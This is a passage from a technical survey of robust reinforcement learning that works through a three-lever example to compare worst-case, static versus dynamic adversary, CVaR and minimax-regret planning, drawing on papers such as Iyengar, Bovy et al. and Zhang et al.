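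The converse does hold if $V^*$ has a flat bottom instead of a sharp one. If S gave a reward of 0.7, pulling it twice would return 1.4 in both environments, which is more than 4/3. $V^*$ would then be flat at its minimum from $p = 1/3$ to $p = 1/2$. For any prior strictly between these, pulling S twice would be the only Bayes-optimal policy. It would also be the robust policy, so the agent would need no randomness and would learn nothing.

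The least favourable prior depends on the rewards and is not a forecast of which environment the agent will face. The adversary has no reason to favour an environment in which the agent does well. If A gave a reward of 1.5 in environment 1 instead of 1, the least favourable probability of environment 1 would drop from 0.44 to about 0.35. Kleine Buening and colleagues cite earlier work showing that the most spread-out prior is not generally the worst one, even though a uniform prior is a common way to express ignorance. In their own experiments, policies computed for an approximately worst-case prior were more robust than those computed for a uniform prior.

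In this example, robustness lowers average performance only slightly. The mixed policy earns 4/3 whatever the prior. If the environments are equally common, the Bayes-optimal policy, A-first, earns 1.4 on average. Choosing the mixed policy instead lowers the average by about 0.07 and raises the worst case from 0.8 to 1.33.

### What the identity needs

The identity fails if the policy must be deterministic. The highest worst-case value of any deterministic policy is 1.2, achieved by pulling S twice, while the minimum of $V^*$ is still 4/3.

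The guarantee of 4/3 also requires that the adversary choose the environment without knowing the result of the agent's die roll. It applies only to the expected return. In environment 2, the agent gets 0.8 in a third of episodes and 1.6 in the others. A designer who needs every episode to go well must go back to choosing S twice, which guarantees 1.2.

The agent also needs memory, both to learn from its rewards and to coordinate its random choices. Suppose the agent presses one of a lock's two buttons at each of two steps. In environment 1, the lock opens, for a reward of 1, only if the agent presses A twice. In environment 2, it opens only if the agent presses B twice. A memoryless agent that tosses a new coin for each press opens the lock with probability 1/4 in either environment, and no other memoryless policy guarantees more. Yet for every prior, some memoryless policy earns at least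 1/2 by pressing the likelier button twice. The two sides of the identity are therefore 1/4 and 1/2 for memoryless policies. An agent that remembers its first press can choose it by a coin toss and then repeat it, which earns 1/2 in both environments. The minimax theorem needs a set of policies that contains every mixture of its members, but as Bovy and colleagues (2026) note, a mixture of memoryless policies may not be memoryless.

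In the three-lever problem, the most a memoryless policy can guarantee is 1.2, by pulling S twice. A policy that guaranteed more would also average more than 1.2 under a uniform prior, which no memoryless policy can do.

The table is finite because the horizon and the list are finite. With an infinite horizon and discounting, we can cut the episode off late enough to change every return by as little as we like. Without discounting, there may be no best policy. In an example from *Multiple-Environment Markov Decision Processes* (Raskin and Sankur, 2014), the agent can repeat an action whose outcome probabilities differ between two environments before it has to make a choice that is right in only one of them. By repeating the action enough times, it can bring its probability of success in both environments as close to 1 as it likes, but no policy succeeds with probability 1 in both.

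### From multiple-environment MDPs to adversarial beliefs

Raskin and Sankur introduced the multiple-environment MDP, a list of MDPs with the same states and actions but different transition probabilities. Their motivating example was a treatment guideline for two populations of patients whom doctors can't tell apart. The treatment has to work for both populations but can adapt to how the patient reacts. Raskin and Sankur studied the probability of reaching a goal rather than total reward, and found that the best strategy may need both randomness and unlimited memory. In their example for memory, the agent watches a random and unbounded number of outcomes before it has to guess the environment. The best guess depends on which environment makes the whole sequence of outcomes more likely, which an agent with finite memory can't always determine.

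In the survey *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024) classify the model as a robust MDP with a finite uncertainty set and static uncertainty. They also describe how to convert it to a POMDP with a hidden environment, and write that off-the-shelf POMDP methods can then maximize reward. This requires a prior over environments, which the conversion does not specify when the objective is the worst-case return. A solver that plans for a single prior may return a policy with a poor worst-case guarantee, as in the three-lever problem.

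In these models the agent sees the state and only the environment is hidden. Bovy and colleagues (2025) drop this restriction. Their multi-environment POMDP is a list of POMDPs that may differ in transitions, observations, rewards and starting states. In their example, a planner protecting endangered birds can pay to control the feral cats that hunt them. One expert believes that when the bird population is low, a round of cat control leaves it low with probability 0.6, while another puts the probability at 0.2. A third agrees with the first about the effect of cat control but disagrees about how often observers mistake a medium population for a low one.

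The same paper introduces the adversarial-belief POMDP, an ordinary POMDP except that a set of initial beliefs $B$ replaces the single belief $b_0$. The agent maximizes its return under the worst belief in $B$. To convert a multi-environment POMDP, Bovy and colleagues put the environment's label into the state, as in the reduction for meta-reinforcement learning, and let $B$ contain every distribution over labels. They add a dummy first step, in which the label determines the first real state. The agent has only one action in this step, so it can't use the step as an extra source of randomness. Dividing later rewards by $\gamma$ makes up for the delay. The reverse conversion works when $B$ contains all distributions over some set of starting states, so in that case the two models are equally general.

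Both models compare returns across environments, so the experts have to measure reward on the same scale. In the three-lever problem, recording environment 2's rewards in units a tenth the size would multiply its returns by ten. Environment 1 would then always be the worst, and the "robust" policy would be A-first.

### Two linear programs and a search

In a finite problem, linear programming finds the least favourable prior and the robust policy together. Let $\Gamma$ be a set of deterministic policies and write $\alpha(m)$ for the return of policy $\alpha$ in environment $m$. The adversary's program looks for the prior that keeps every policy's average return as low as possible:

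$$\min_{b,\,v} \; v \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_m \alpha(m)\, b(m) \le v \;\text{ for every } \alpha \in \Gamma .$$

The agent's program looks for the mixture with the highest return in every environment:

$$\max_{y,\,v} \; v \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{\alpha \in \Gamma} \alpha(m)\, y(\alpha) \ge v \;\text{ for every } m .$$

Both $b$ and $y$ must be probability distributions. For the three levers, the adversary's program returns $b = (4/9, 5/9)$, and the agent's program assigns probability 1/3 to A-first, 2/3 to B-first and 0 to S twice. Both programs give $v = 4/3$. They are duals of each other, so their optimal values are equal by linear programming duality. This is another proof of the minimax identity.

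$\Gamma$ is hard to obtain because the number of deterministic policies grows very quickly with the horizon. Heuristic search value iteration (HSVI), an established POMDP algorithm, avoids listing them all. It keeps a lower and an upper bound on $V^*$ and improves them by searching forward from the initial belief, following the most promising actions and the observations that lead to beliefs whose values are least certain. It stops when the bounds nearly meet at the initial belief. A robust problem doesn't specify an initial belief, so AB-HSVI (Bovy and colleagues, 2025) recomputes one between searches by solving the adversary's program for the policies found so far. It stops when the bounds nearly meet at the current worst prior. Solving the agent's program then gives the mixture of policies to play.

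The three-lever problem shows how the two parts interact. AB-HSVI starts from the policies that repeat a single action, which return (2, 0), (0, 1.6) and (1.2, 1.2) in the two environments. With only these policies, the worst-case value is 1.2, and the adversary's program may return any $p$ from 0.25 to 0.6. If it returns 0.6, searching from that prior finds A-first, which earns 1.52 there. The adversary then moves to a prior between 0.25 and 1/3, where A-first earns no more than 1.2, and searching from there finds B-first. With both policies in $\Gamma$, the worst prior moves to 4/9 and no search can improve on 4/3.

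Bovy and colleagues tested AB-HSVI on RockSample, a standard benchmark in which a robot moves around a grid of rocks. The reward is 10 for sampling a good rock and −10 for sampling a bad one. The robot can check a rock from a distance, but the check is less reliable from farther away. In the original problem, each rock is good with probability 1/2. In the robust version, the robot knows how many rocks are good, and the adversary picks which ones. The table gives results for a 3×3 grid with one good rock, so there are as many environments as rocks.

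| Rocks | Seconds to solve each environment separately, in total | Seconds for AB-HSVI | Ratio | Return if the robot knows the environment | Robust return | Worst return if it assumes the wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19.67 | 41.68 | 2.11 | 16.31 to 17.65 | 15.55 | −1.35 |
| 3 | 43.82 | 774.99 | 17.68 | 15.88 to 17.60 | 14.17 | −0.88 |
| 4 | 43.65 | 2,840.85 | 65.09 | 17.17 to 18.07 | 14.37 | −1.35 |

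With five rocks, AB-HSVI didn't finish within an hour. Grid size affects the ratio much less, and with two rocks on a 6×6 grid the ratio was 2.50. But layout affects the absolute time. On a 4×4 grid, moving two rocks from beside the robot's starting point to distant corners raised the time from 131 to 1,589 seconds.

The robust policy scores a few points lower than a policy that knows the environment, and far higher than one that acts on a wrong guess. But a wrong guess is a weak baseline, because the robot then plans as if it already knew which rock was good. Bovy and colleagues don't report a comparison with the Bayes-optimal policy for a uniform prior, which would be more informative because that policy also checks the rocks when that is worthwhile.

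The bird problem was harder, although 65 of 100 randomly generated versions with three experts took less than 30 seconds to solve. Solving time also depended on what the experts disagreed about. In an instance with three population levels and five experts, AB-HSVI took 176 seconds when they disagreed only about observations, but didn't finish within an hour when they disagreed only about the effects of actions.

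### Following the gradient

Galesloot, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Finite-Memory Policy Gradients for Hidden-Model POMDPs*, give up the guarantee of an optimal solution to handle much longer lists. A hidden-model POMDP is a multi-environment POMDP in which only transitions and rewards differ. Their method, RFPG, looks for a finite-state controller, a policy whose memory is always in one of a few states. It alternates between two steps:

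1. Find the environment in which the current policy does worst.
2. Adjust the policy for ten gradient steps to raise its return in that environment.

Checking each environment separately to find the worst one would take too long for large lists. Because many environments share most of their transitions, RFPG merges the shared parts and searches the combined model with a formal verification tool.

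If we apply this idea to the three levers, with $q$ again the probability of A-first, environment 1 is the worst when $q$ is below 1/3, so the gradient raises $q$. Above 1/3, environment 2 is the worst and the gradient lowers $q$. With shrinking steps, $q$ converges to 1/3. The return changes with $q$ at a rate of 1 in environment 1 and $-0.8$ in environment 2, so the upward and downward steps cancel when 4/9 of the steps use environment 1. The share of steps in each environment approximates the least favourable prior, although the method never represents a prior.

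This assurance does not extend to larger problems. A step that helps in the current worst environment may hurt in another, so the worst-case return can fall from one round to the next. When time runs out, RFPG therefore keeps the best policy it has found.

Galesloot and colleagues compared RFPG with the same kind of gradient ascent on the average return under a uniform prior, using sets of ten environments from each of six benchmarks. With worst-case scores scaled so that RFPG's is 1, the averaging method scored 0.95 to 0.98 on the three simpler benchmarks, but only 0.85, 0.68 and 0.61 on the three more complex ones. This comparison, which the RockSample results lack, suggests that a uniform prior is a good substitute for the worst-case prior in some problems but not in others.

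They then tested the policies on the full lists. In the largest benchmark, with about 131,000 environments, a policy that RFPG trained on only ten of them scored 0.91 relative to one it trained on all of them. The best competing policy trained on the same ten scored 0.64. In a benchmark with 1,600 environments, RFPG's policy for ten environments scored 1.23, so it had a better worst case over all 1,600 than the policy trained on all of them. An optimal policy for the full list would have had at least as good a worst case as any other, so RFPG's training on all 1,600 stopped well short of the optimum.

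### Is the worst case too pessimistic?

A common objection to worst-case planning is that it misses opportunities when the worst case doesn't occur. Raskin and Sankur raise this objection to models in which the adversary can choose new transition probabilities at each step. They call the results "overly pessimistic" because these models leave out what the agent can learn from its history. If the environment stays fixed, the agent can learn which one it is in and stop guarding against the others.

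When episodes of the three-lever problem last more than two pulls, A-first and B-first find the best lever on the first pull and then stay on it. No policy can guarantee more than 0.8 per pull, because even the oracle policy earns only that much in environment 2.

| Pulls | Best guarantee without memory | Best guarantee with memory | Oracle policy in environment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
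| 2 | 1.2 | 1.33 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 2.22 | 2.4 |
| 4 | 2.4 | 3.11 | 3.2 |
| 5 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 10 | 6 | 8 | 8 |

With five or more pulls, the robust agent plays B-first without mixing and guarantees as much reward as it could if it knew the worst environment from the start. With ten pulls, it earns 9 in environment 1, where the oracle earns 10. If the environments are equally likely, it averages 8.5, compared with 8.6 for the Bayes-optimal policy.

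Galesloot and colleagues found the same kind of behaviour in a small grid where an obstacle may be in any of three places and wind blows the agent off course. The agent can't see its position, only whether there is an obstacle in its row. A policy planned for one obstacle position hits the obstacle at least once on average when it is in one of the other two. With RFPG's policy, the agent uses two memory states to work out where the obstacle is, and has at most about a 2% chance of hitting it in any of the three positions.

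Learning improves the worst-case return only if exploration loses little reward in the worst environment. Suppose the list also contains the third environment from the earlier discussion of wrong priors, in which A and B both give 0 and S still gives 0.6. With ten pulls, the most an agent can earn there is 6, by pulling S every time. This policy also earns 6 in the other environments, so it is the robust policy, and the agent never finds out that it could have earned 10 in environment 1. Trying A once would lower its return in environment 3. An agent with a prior would weight this loss by the probability of environment 3. If that probability were 1% and the rest were split evenly, trying A, then B and then falling back on S would earn about 8.6 on average. The robust agent would still pull S every time and earn 6, because the list doesn't specify how probable each environment is.

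The objection therefore applies fully to lists that contain an environment where exploring loses reward and finds nothing better. The conservative agent that never leaves the one lever it has data for faces such a list, since its data can't rule out that the other lever is worthless. In return, the designer gets protection that a wrong prior can't provide, since an agent whose prior leaves out environment 3 never falls back on S there.

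A list of environments can also be too pessimistic for the objective to be useful. If it includes an environment where every lever gives zero reward, all policies guarantee exactly 0 and are equally robust. Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid this by measuring how far a policy falls short of the oracle in each environment, so an environment where no policy can get any reward doesn't count against the policy.

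## Where the robust reduction fails: adversaries that change the model

The guarantee of 4/3 in the three-lever problem depends on the environment staying the same for both pulls. Suppose it switches from 1 to 2 after the first pull. The robust policy pulls A first with probability 1/3 and B first otherwise. In environment 1, A gives 1 and B gives 0, and after either result the policy pulls A second. A gives 0 in environment 2, so the policy gets a reward of 1 only when it starts with A, and its expected return is 1/3.

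Under dynamic uncertainty, the adversary may choose the environment again at every step. Here it can make memory useless by tossing a fair coin before each pull. The first reward then carries no information about the second environment, and the levers have expected rewards of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.6 on every pull, so no policy can average more than 1.2 over two pulls against this adversary. Pulling S twice guarantees 1.2, so the best guarantee falls from 4/3 to 1.2. With ten pulls, the guarantee falls from 8 to 6.

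In the reduction to a POMDP with an adversarial prior, the hidden label stays fixed for the whole episode, so the reduction doesn't cover an environment that changes during the episode. But most of the theory of robust reinforcement learning grew out of this dynamic case, which is easier to solve than the fixed one when the uncertainty set meets one condition.

### Rectangular uncertainty

Iyengar developed the standard theory in *Robust dynamic programming* (2005, circulated from 2002), and Nilim and El Ghaoui developed it independently in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (2005). Designers usually estimate transition probabilities from data, and a policy that is optimal for the estimates can do badly if they are slightly off. A robust MDP therefore replaces each distribution over next states with a set of distributions $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$, such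 as all those within a statistical margin of error of the estimate. When the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, the adversary picks a distribution from this set.

The condition is rectangularity. Suppose a robot has to get through two doors and has one try at each. The first opens with probability $p$ and the second with probability $q$, both between 0.1 and 0.9. If every pair $(p,q)$ is possible, the uncertainty set is a square. This set is rectangular because the adversary's choice at one door doesn't limit its choice at the other. If the doors share a power supply so that $q = 1-p$, the set is only a diagonal of that square and is not rectangular. The robot's worst chance of getting through both doors is 0.01 with the rectangular set and 0.09 with the shared power supply.

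In general, an uncertainty set is $(s,a)$-rectangular if it contains every combination of one distribution from each $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$. The adversary can then minimize separately for each pair of state and action, and the best worst-case return satisfies the robust Bellman equation:

$$V(s) = \max_a \min_{p \in \mathcal{P}(s,a)} \sum_{s'} p(s')\,\big[\, r(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s') \,\big].$$

This is the ordinary equation for an MDP with a minimum inside it. Iyengar proves that repeatedly applying the right side converges to the solution, and that a memoryless deterministic policy can achieve a value as close to that solution as desired. On random problems with 500 states and 10 actions, Iyengar's robust algorithm needed about as many iterations as the ordinary one and took about twice as long. In a preliminary experiment on when to stop a random process, with sets wide enough for 95% confidence,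 the robust policy earned about 15% less than the ordinary policy if the estimates were right, but more than 2.5 times as much in the worst case.

For the linked doors, the equation gives the wrong answer. Solving it backwards gives a worst-case chance of 0.1 at the second door and then 0.01 for both doors, although every possible model gives at least 0.09.

In a more striking example from Iyengar, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or green in an unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball, tells the agent whether it is green, and later reveals its exact colour. The probability of red is 1/3 whatever the proportion. But a rectangular adversary can assume that there are no blue balls when computing the chance that the ball isn't green, and no green balls when computing the chance that a ball that isn't green is red. Both chances are 1/3, so a bet that pays 1 on red appears to be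 worth only 1/9.

The list of environments in the three-lever problem isn't rectangular either. If we treat the reward as part of the next state, the smallest rectangular set that contains both environments allows A to give 1 or 0 and B to give 0 or 0.8, in any combination. When A and B both give 0, no policy can earn more than 1.2, even if the environment never changes. Making the set rectangular is therefore enough to lose the benefit of learning.

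Rectangular uncertainty sets can be highly conservative, and general sets are intractable. As a compromise, Goyal and Grand-Clément (2018), in *Robust Markov Decision Process*, let the transition probabilities depend on a shared set of uncertain factors, so that probabilities in different states can vary together.

### Iyengar's lemma and what it leaves out

Iyengar compares two adversaries. The static one must use the same distribution every time the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, whereas the dynamic one may use a different member of $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$ each time. The lemma assumes a rectangular set, an infinite horizon with discounting, and a stationary policy $\pi$, which means a memoryless policy that applies the same rule at every step. Under these conditions, the worst-case returns are equal from every state:

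$$V^{\pi}_{\text{static}}(s) = V^{\pi}_{\text{dynamic}}(s).$$

The static value is at least as high as the dynamic value, because a dynamic adversary can do anything a static one can. The two are equal when the agent follows a stationary policy, because the adversary then faces an ordinary MDP in which it chooses distributions and gains whatever the agent loses. In an MDP, some memoryless policy is optimal, or nearly optimal if the choices are infinite. A memoryless adversary uses the same distribution whenever it meets the same state and action, so it is static.

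The lemma compares the adversaries for a given stationary policy, so it doesn't cover policies with memory. Iyengar adds that stationary policies are not optimal against a static adversary, and refers to Cover's universal portfolios, investment strategies that learn from past prices and nearly match the best fixed portfolio in hindsight.

That remark doesn't hold for the worst-case return when the set is $(s,a)$-rectangular. The distributions that attain the minimum in the robust Bellman equation, one for each state and action, make up a single model $P^*$, which is in the set because the set is rectangular. In this model, $V$ satisfies the ordinary Bellman equation, so no policy can achieve a return above $V$, even with memory. The robust memoryless policy already guarantees $V$.

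Memory can still raise the agent's return in models other than $P^*$, which is the kind of benefit universal portfolios offer. If the set isn't rectangular, memory can also raise the worst-case return, as in the three-lever problem, where it rises from 1.2 to 4/3.

In the terms used for fixed environments, $P^*$ is a least favourable prior that puts all its weight on one model. The agent then has nothing to infer, so the POMDP reduces to an MDP. This is why policies in classical robust theory don't need memory. By contrast, the least favourable prior for the three levers is split between two environments, so the agent can learn which one it is in.

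The survey by Suilen and colleagues lists which policies are sufficient for discounted rewards against a static adversary, based on results by Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem. For convex sets, which contain every weighted average of their members, the classes are as follows:

| What the adversary can choose separately | Policies that are sufficient |
|---|---|
| A distribution for each state and action | Memoryless and deterministic |
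| Distributions for each state, linked across its actions | Memoryless, perhaps stochastic |
| Nothing, because choices in different states are linked | History-dependent, perhaps stochastic |

The three-lever problem has only one visible state, so it would belong in the middle row if its set were convex. A convex set containing both environments would also include a model in which A gives 1 on a random half of its pulls and B gives 0.8 on a random half. In that model the levers are worth an average of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.6 on every pull, and the guarantee is again 1.2. Memory helps in the original problem because its list contains no such model.

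### Stickiness and the order of play

When the agent sees only part of its state, static and dynamic uncertainty can give different answers even for rectangular sets. A policy in a POMDP usually depends on the past, so the agent may behave differently on two visits to the same state. A dynamic adversary can exploit this by changing the model between the visits. Bovy and colleagues (2024) construct a small example with a rectangular set in which the agent can guarantee 66⅔ against a static adversary but only 65½ against a dynamic one.

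Stickiness describes when the adversary's choices become permanent. A stickiness function takes an uncertain quantity, the adversary's observation, and the agent's action, and returns 1 if the adversary must keep its current choice from then on. Uncertainty is static under full stickiness and dynamic under zero stickiness.

Bovy and colleagues illustrate stickiness with a delivery drone that may drift off course. If the cause is a dented blade, the probability of drifting is unknown but fixed, so stickiness is full. If the cause is wind, the probability keeps changing, so stickiness is zero. Other cases fall in between. For example, a city may try out several placements for monitors in its no-fly zones before choosing a final one. The probability of detecting the drone can change during the trial but is fixed once the placement is final. They model this by making the choice stick when the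 drone appears in a no-fly zone.

The result also depends on whether the adversary chooses before or after it sees the agent's latest action. In an example where one uncertain probability affects two actions in opposite ways, the agent can guarantee 150 if the adversary chooses first but only 30 if the agent does. The same effect appears in the three-lever problem if we remove S and allow one pull. If the adversary chooses first, the agent can guarantee 4/9 by pulling A with probability 4/9. If the adversary chooses after seeing which lever the agent pulls, it can always pick the environment where that lever gives nothing, so the guarantee is 0.

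Bovy and colleagues find that existing algorithms for robust POMDPs make different, often unstated assumptions about these two matters. Two correct algorithms can therefore return different policies for what looks like the same problem.

Their general model is a partially observable stochastic game, in which two players act in a shared process and each sees only part of it. They convert a robust POMDP into such a game by adding the adversary's permanent choices to the state:

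1. The agent observes what it can of the state and picks an action.
2. The adversary makes its own observation and picks values for the uncertain quantities, keeping any that have already become permanent.
3. The process moves to a new state according to those values, and the record of permanent choices grows if any of the new ones stick.

This describes the version in which the agent moves first. Policies in the robust POMDP correspond one-to-one with policies in the game and earn the same returns. With a finite horizon, the game has a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies from which neither player gains by deviating alone. Whether one always exists for a discounted infinite horizon is an open problem.

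The minimax identity therefore still holds for finite horizons, but the adversary now chooses a strategy instead of a prior over environments. Making the hidden label stand for a strategy would keep the earlier form but require many more labels. Even an adversary that ignores everything the agent does can schedule two environments over ten pulls in $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ ways, and there are far more strategies that react to the agent.

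### Attacks on what the agent sees

An adversary can also falsify the agent's observations without changing the environment. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) studies an agent that would otherwise see the full state. When the true state is $s$, the adversary shows the agent a false state $\hat{s}$ drawn from a distribution $\nu(\hat{s} \mid s)$, limited to states close to $s$. The transitions and rewards still depend on the true state.

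If $\nu$ is fixed and depends only on the current state, the agent faces a POMDP with hidden state $s$, observation $\hat{s}$ and observation function $\nu$. As in the corridor example, the hidden state changes as the agent acts. Zhang and colleagues contrast this adversary with one that changes the environment directly, for example by pushing a robot. If that second adversary is fixed and the agent sees the true state after each push, the agent faces an ordinary MDP.

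Zhang and colleagues show the difference memory can make on a small grid with a target and several traps. The adversary can report any neighbouring cell as the agent's position. The policy that is optimal without an attack repeatedly runs into a trap when attacked. With the adversary held fixed, a standard POMDP solver found a controller with eight memory states that achieves a close to perfect return.

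This controller only has to beat one known adversary, but that adversary could change its attack in response. For larger problems, Zhang and colleagues therefore alternately train the agent and the adversary, so that each keeps adapting to the other. They tested this on four simulated robots, with and without an LSTM. The table gives average returns under the strongest of several attacks. All agents were trained with PPO.

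| Robot | Ordinary training, no memory | Ordinary training, LSTM | Adversarial training, no memory | Adversarial training, LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 636 | 784 | 976 | 1,224 |
| Walker2d | 1,086 | 1,259 | 2,213 | 3,219 |
| Ant | −872 | −513 | 33 | 716 |
| HalfCheetah | −660 | −886 | 2,170 | 2,485 |

Memory without adversarial training gave little protection, and on HalfCheetah it was associated with a lower return. With adversarial training, the LSTM did better on all four robots, though the gain on HalfCheetah was small compared with the variation between episodes. Each figure comes from a single agent, the one with median robustness out of 21.

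Memory also addresses only part of the problem. The Ant agent with an LSTM and adversarial training earned about 5,600 without an attack but only 716 with one. Adding a penalty for large changes in behaviour after small changes in the input raised its return under attack to 3,765. Much of the damage evidently came from the network's sensitivity to its input, which the POMDP doesn't describe.

### A constraint that holds only if the model stays fixed

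Memory can matter in robust MDPs with fully visible states and rectangular sets if the agent must also meet a constraint. Ganguly and Ghosh (2025), in *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust Constrained MDP*, consider an agent that maximizes its worst-case reward while keeping its worst-case total utility above a threshold, where utility is a second quantity that might measure safety, for example.

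In one example, the agent first passes through one of two states. One gives a reward of 1 and the other a utility of 1. Both lead to the same final state, where the agent chooses between a reward of 1 and a utility of 1. The threshold for utility is 1. An agent that remembers its route can always choose whichever it lacks, so it ends with 1 of each. A memoryless agent has to choose with the same probabilities after both routes. If the adversary can set the chance of either route anywhere between 0.2 and 0.8, the memoryless agent must choose utility at least 80% of the time to meet the threshold, and can then guarantee a reward of at most 0.4.

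Because the agent needs memory, it matters again whether the adversary is static. Ganguly and Ghosh show this with a policy that goes left or right with equal probability. Going right gives an immediate utility of 0.5, and going left gives none. Both routes lead to the same middle state, from which the agent moves to X with probability $p$ and to Y otherwise. If it went left, it then collects a utility of 0.5 at X and none at Y, and these payoffs are swapped if it went right.

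The expected utility is $p/2$ after going left and $1/2 + (1-p)/2$ after going right. These average to 0.5 for every $p$, so the policy meets a threshold of 0.5 against any static adversary. A dynamic adversary can choose $p$ after seeing which way the agent went. If $p$ can be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8, it picks 0.2 after left and 0.8 after right. The expected utility is then 0.1 after left and 0.6 after right, or 0.35 on average, so the policy misses the threshold.

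Ganguly and Ghosh respond by including the utility still needed in the visible state and planning against the dynamic adversary. A constraint that holds against this adversary also holds if the model never changes, but the agent may give up some reward for the extra protection.

### Does the unknown stay fixed, drift or react?

To choose between these models, a designer can first ask whether the unknown stays the same until the agent returns to a similar situation and can use what it learned. Iyengar compares routing in two kinds of network with uncertain delays. A driver who returns to the same junction may find that traffic has changed completely, so a dynamic adversary is reasonable. Data networks work much faster, so the delay on a link may be the same on the next visit.

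If the unknown is fixed, the agent should have memory and the designer should plan against a static adversary. Zouitine, Geist and Rachelson (2024) argue in *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* that the unknown is usually fixed in practice. For example, an aircraft controller may have to work for a range of masses and shapes, but these don't change at every time step. They nevertheless consider only stationary policies, so that Iyengar's lemma applies and they can solve a series of ordinary reinforcement learning problems. They note that the best policy against a static adversary may not be stationary and that finding it is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves all such problems efficiently. Restricting the policy to be stationary prevents the controller from learning which aircraft it is flying.

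Learning is still worthwhile when the environment changes slowly. Suppose the adversary picks the first environment in the three-lever problem, and the environment then switches between pulls with a known probability $\varepsilon$. The agent can randomize between pulling A first and pulling B first, which guarantees it $4/3 - 8\varepsilon/9$, or 1.24 when $\varepsilon$ is 0.1. At 0.15 the guarantee equals the 1.2 from pulling S twice, and above that S is the better choice, unless a switch is so likely that the agent can predict it reliably. With more pulls per episode, learning would be worthwhile at higher values of $\varepsilon$.

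If the designer can't say how fast the unknown drifts, planning for a dynamic adversary is the cautious choice. In the two-pull problem, this lowers the guarantee by 0.13 if the environment turns out to be fixed, whereas planning for a fixed environment can leave the agent with 1/3 instead of 1.2 if the environment changes. But the loss from planning cautiously grows with episode length, reaching 2 over ten pulls.

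If the unknown reacts to the agent, as a competitor or an attacker does, the designer needs to model the problem as a game and specify what the opponent can observe, including whether it sees the agent's latest action. If the opponent sees each lever pull before choosing the environment, the policy that guaranteed 4/3 in a fixed environment earns nothing, while pulling S twice still earns 1.2.

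## Between average and worst case: risk, regret and safety constraints

Under worst-case planning, a very unlikely environment can determine the whole policy, whereas a terrible return in a rare environment barely lowers the average. Other objectives lie between these two or replace return with a different measure, and they change the best policy even in the three-lever problem.

### Averaging over the worst tasks

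Conditional value at risk (CVaR) comes from finance. At level $\alpha$, the CVaR of a policy over tasks is its average return in the worst fraction $\alpha$ of tasks, ranked by the policy's expected return in each. With $\alpha = 1$ this is the ordinary average, and as $\alpha$ approaches 0 it becomes the worst case. It can also be written as

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(\pi) = \min_{b} \sum_m b(m)\, V^{\pi}_m \quad \text{subject to} \quad b(m) \le \frac{b_0(m)}{\alpha} \;\text{ for every } m,$$

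where $b$ is a probability distribution over tasks. An adversary reweights the prior $b_0$ but can't make any task more than $1/\alpha$ times as likely. Its best choice is to give the worst task as much weight as allowed, then the next worst, until the weights add up to 1. That is the same as averaging over the worst fraction $\alpha$.

*Robust and Adaptive Planning under Model Uncertainty* (Sharma, Harrison and colleagues, 2019) treats this as a game in which the agent chooses a history-dependent policy and the adversary chooses a reweighted prior. The minimax theorem applies as before, so the best achievable CVaR is the lowest $V^*$ among the priors the adversary may choose.

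In the three-lever problem with a uniform prior and $\alpha = 0.9$, the adversary can give environment 1 any probability from 4/9 to 5/9. $V^*$ has its minimum, 4/3, at 4/9. Every smaller $\alpha$ also allows 4/9, so the best CVaR is 4/3 for all $\alpha \le 0.9$, and the maximin mixture achieves it. Between 0.9 and 1, A-first is best, and its CVaR is $2 - 0.6/\alpha$, which rises from 4/3 to 1.4. The worst-case policy is already optimal at $\alpha = 0.9$ because the least favourable prior is close to uniform.

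CVaR and the worst case differ much more when the bad environment is rare. Take the earlier ten-pull example in which a third environment, where only S pays, has probability 1%. The worst-case policy always pulls S and earns 6. Suppose the agent instead tries B, then A if B pays nothing, then S if A also pays nothing. It earns 9, 8 and 4.8 in the three environments. At $\alpha = 0.1$ the adversary can raise the third environment's probability to at most 10%, so the CVaR of this policy is $0.1 \times 4.8 + 0.9 \times 8 = 7.68$.

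### Regret against the oracle

Another option is to judge the agent by its regret, which is the oracle policy's return in an environment minus the agent's return. A minimax regret policy minimizes the largest regret across environments.

With two pulls, the oracle earns 2 and 1.6 in the two environments, so A-first has regrets of 0 and 0.8, and B-first has regrets of 1 and 0. An agent that plays A-first with probability $q$ and B-first otherwise has regrets of $1-q$ and $0.8q$. Both equal 4/9 at $q = 5/9$, and no policy has a smaller maximum regret.

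| Objective (uniform prior where needed) | Probability of A-first | Return in environment 1 | Return in environment 2 | Average return | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 1 | 2 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| Worst case, or CVaR below 0.9 | 1/3 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| Minimax regret | 5/9 | 1.56 | 1.16 | 1.36 | 0.44 |

The adversary's best prior is 4/9 under both the worst-case and the regret objective. The oracle's return doesn't depend on the agent, so it doesn't change which policies are optimal for a given prior, only how the agent should mix them. Under regret, the agent starts with A more often because it can fall further short of the oracle in environment 1. As a result, it can guarantee a return of only 1.16, slightly less than it would get by pulling S twice.

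Using regret also changes which policy is best when the list includes the third environment. Over ten pulls, always choosing S has regrets of 4, 2 and 0 in the three environments, while trying B, then A, then S has regrets of 1, 0 and 1.2. A designer who wants low regret therefore wants the agent to explore, even though exploring lowers its worst-case return.

### Why environment designers use regret

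Often the designer has a simulator with free parameters, such as the positions of the walls in a maze, instead of a list of environments. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) connects three ways of choosing these parameters to classical rules for making decisions when probabilities are unknown. Domain randomization redraws the parameters at random for each episode, which follows Laplace's rule of treating all possibilities as equally likely. An adversary that minimizes the agent's return follows Wald's maximin rule, and one that maximizes the agent's regret follows Savage's minimax regret rule.

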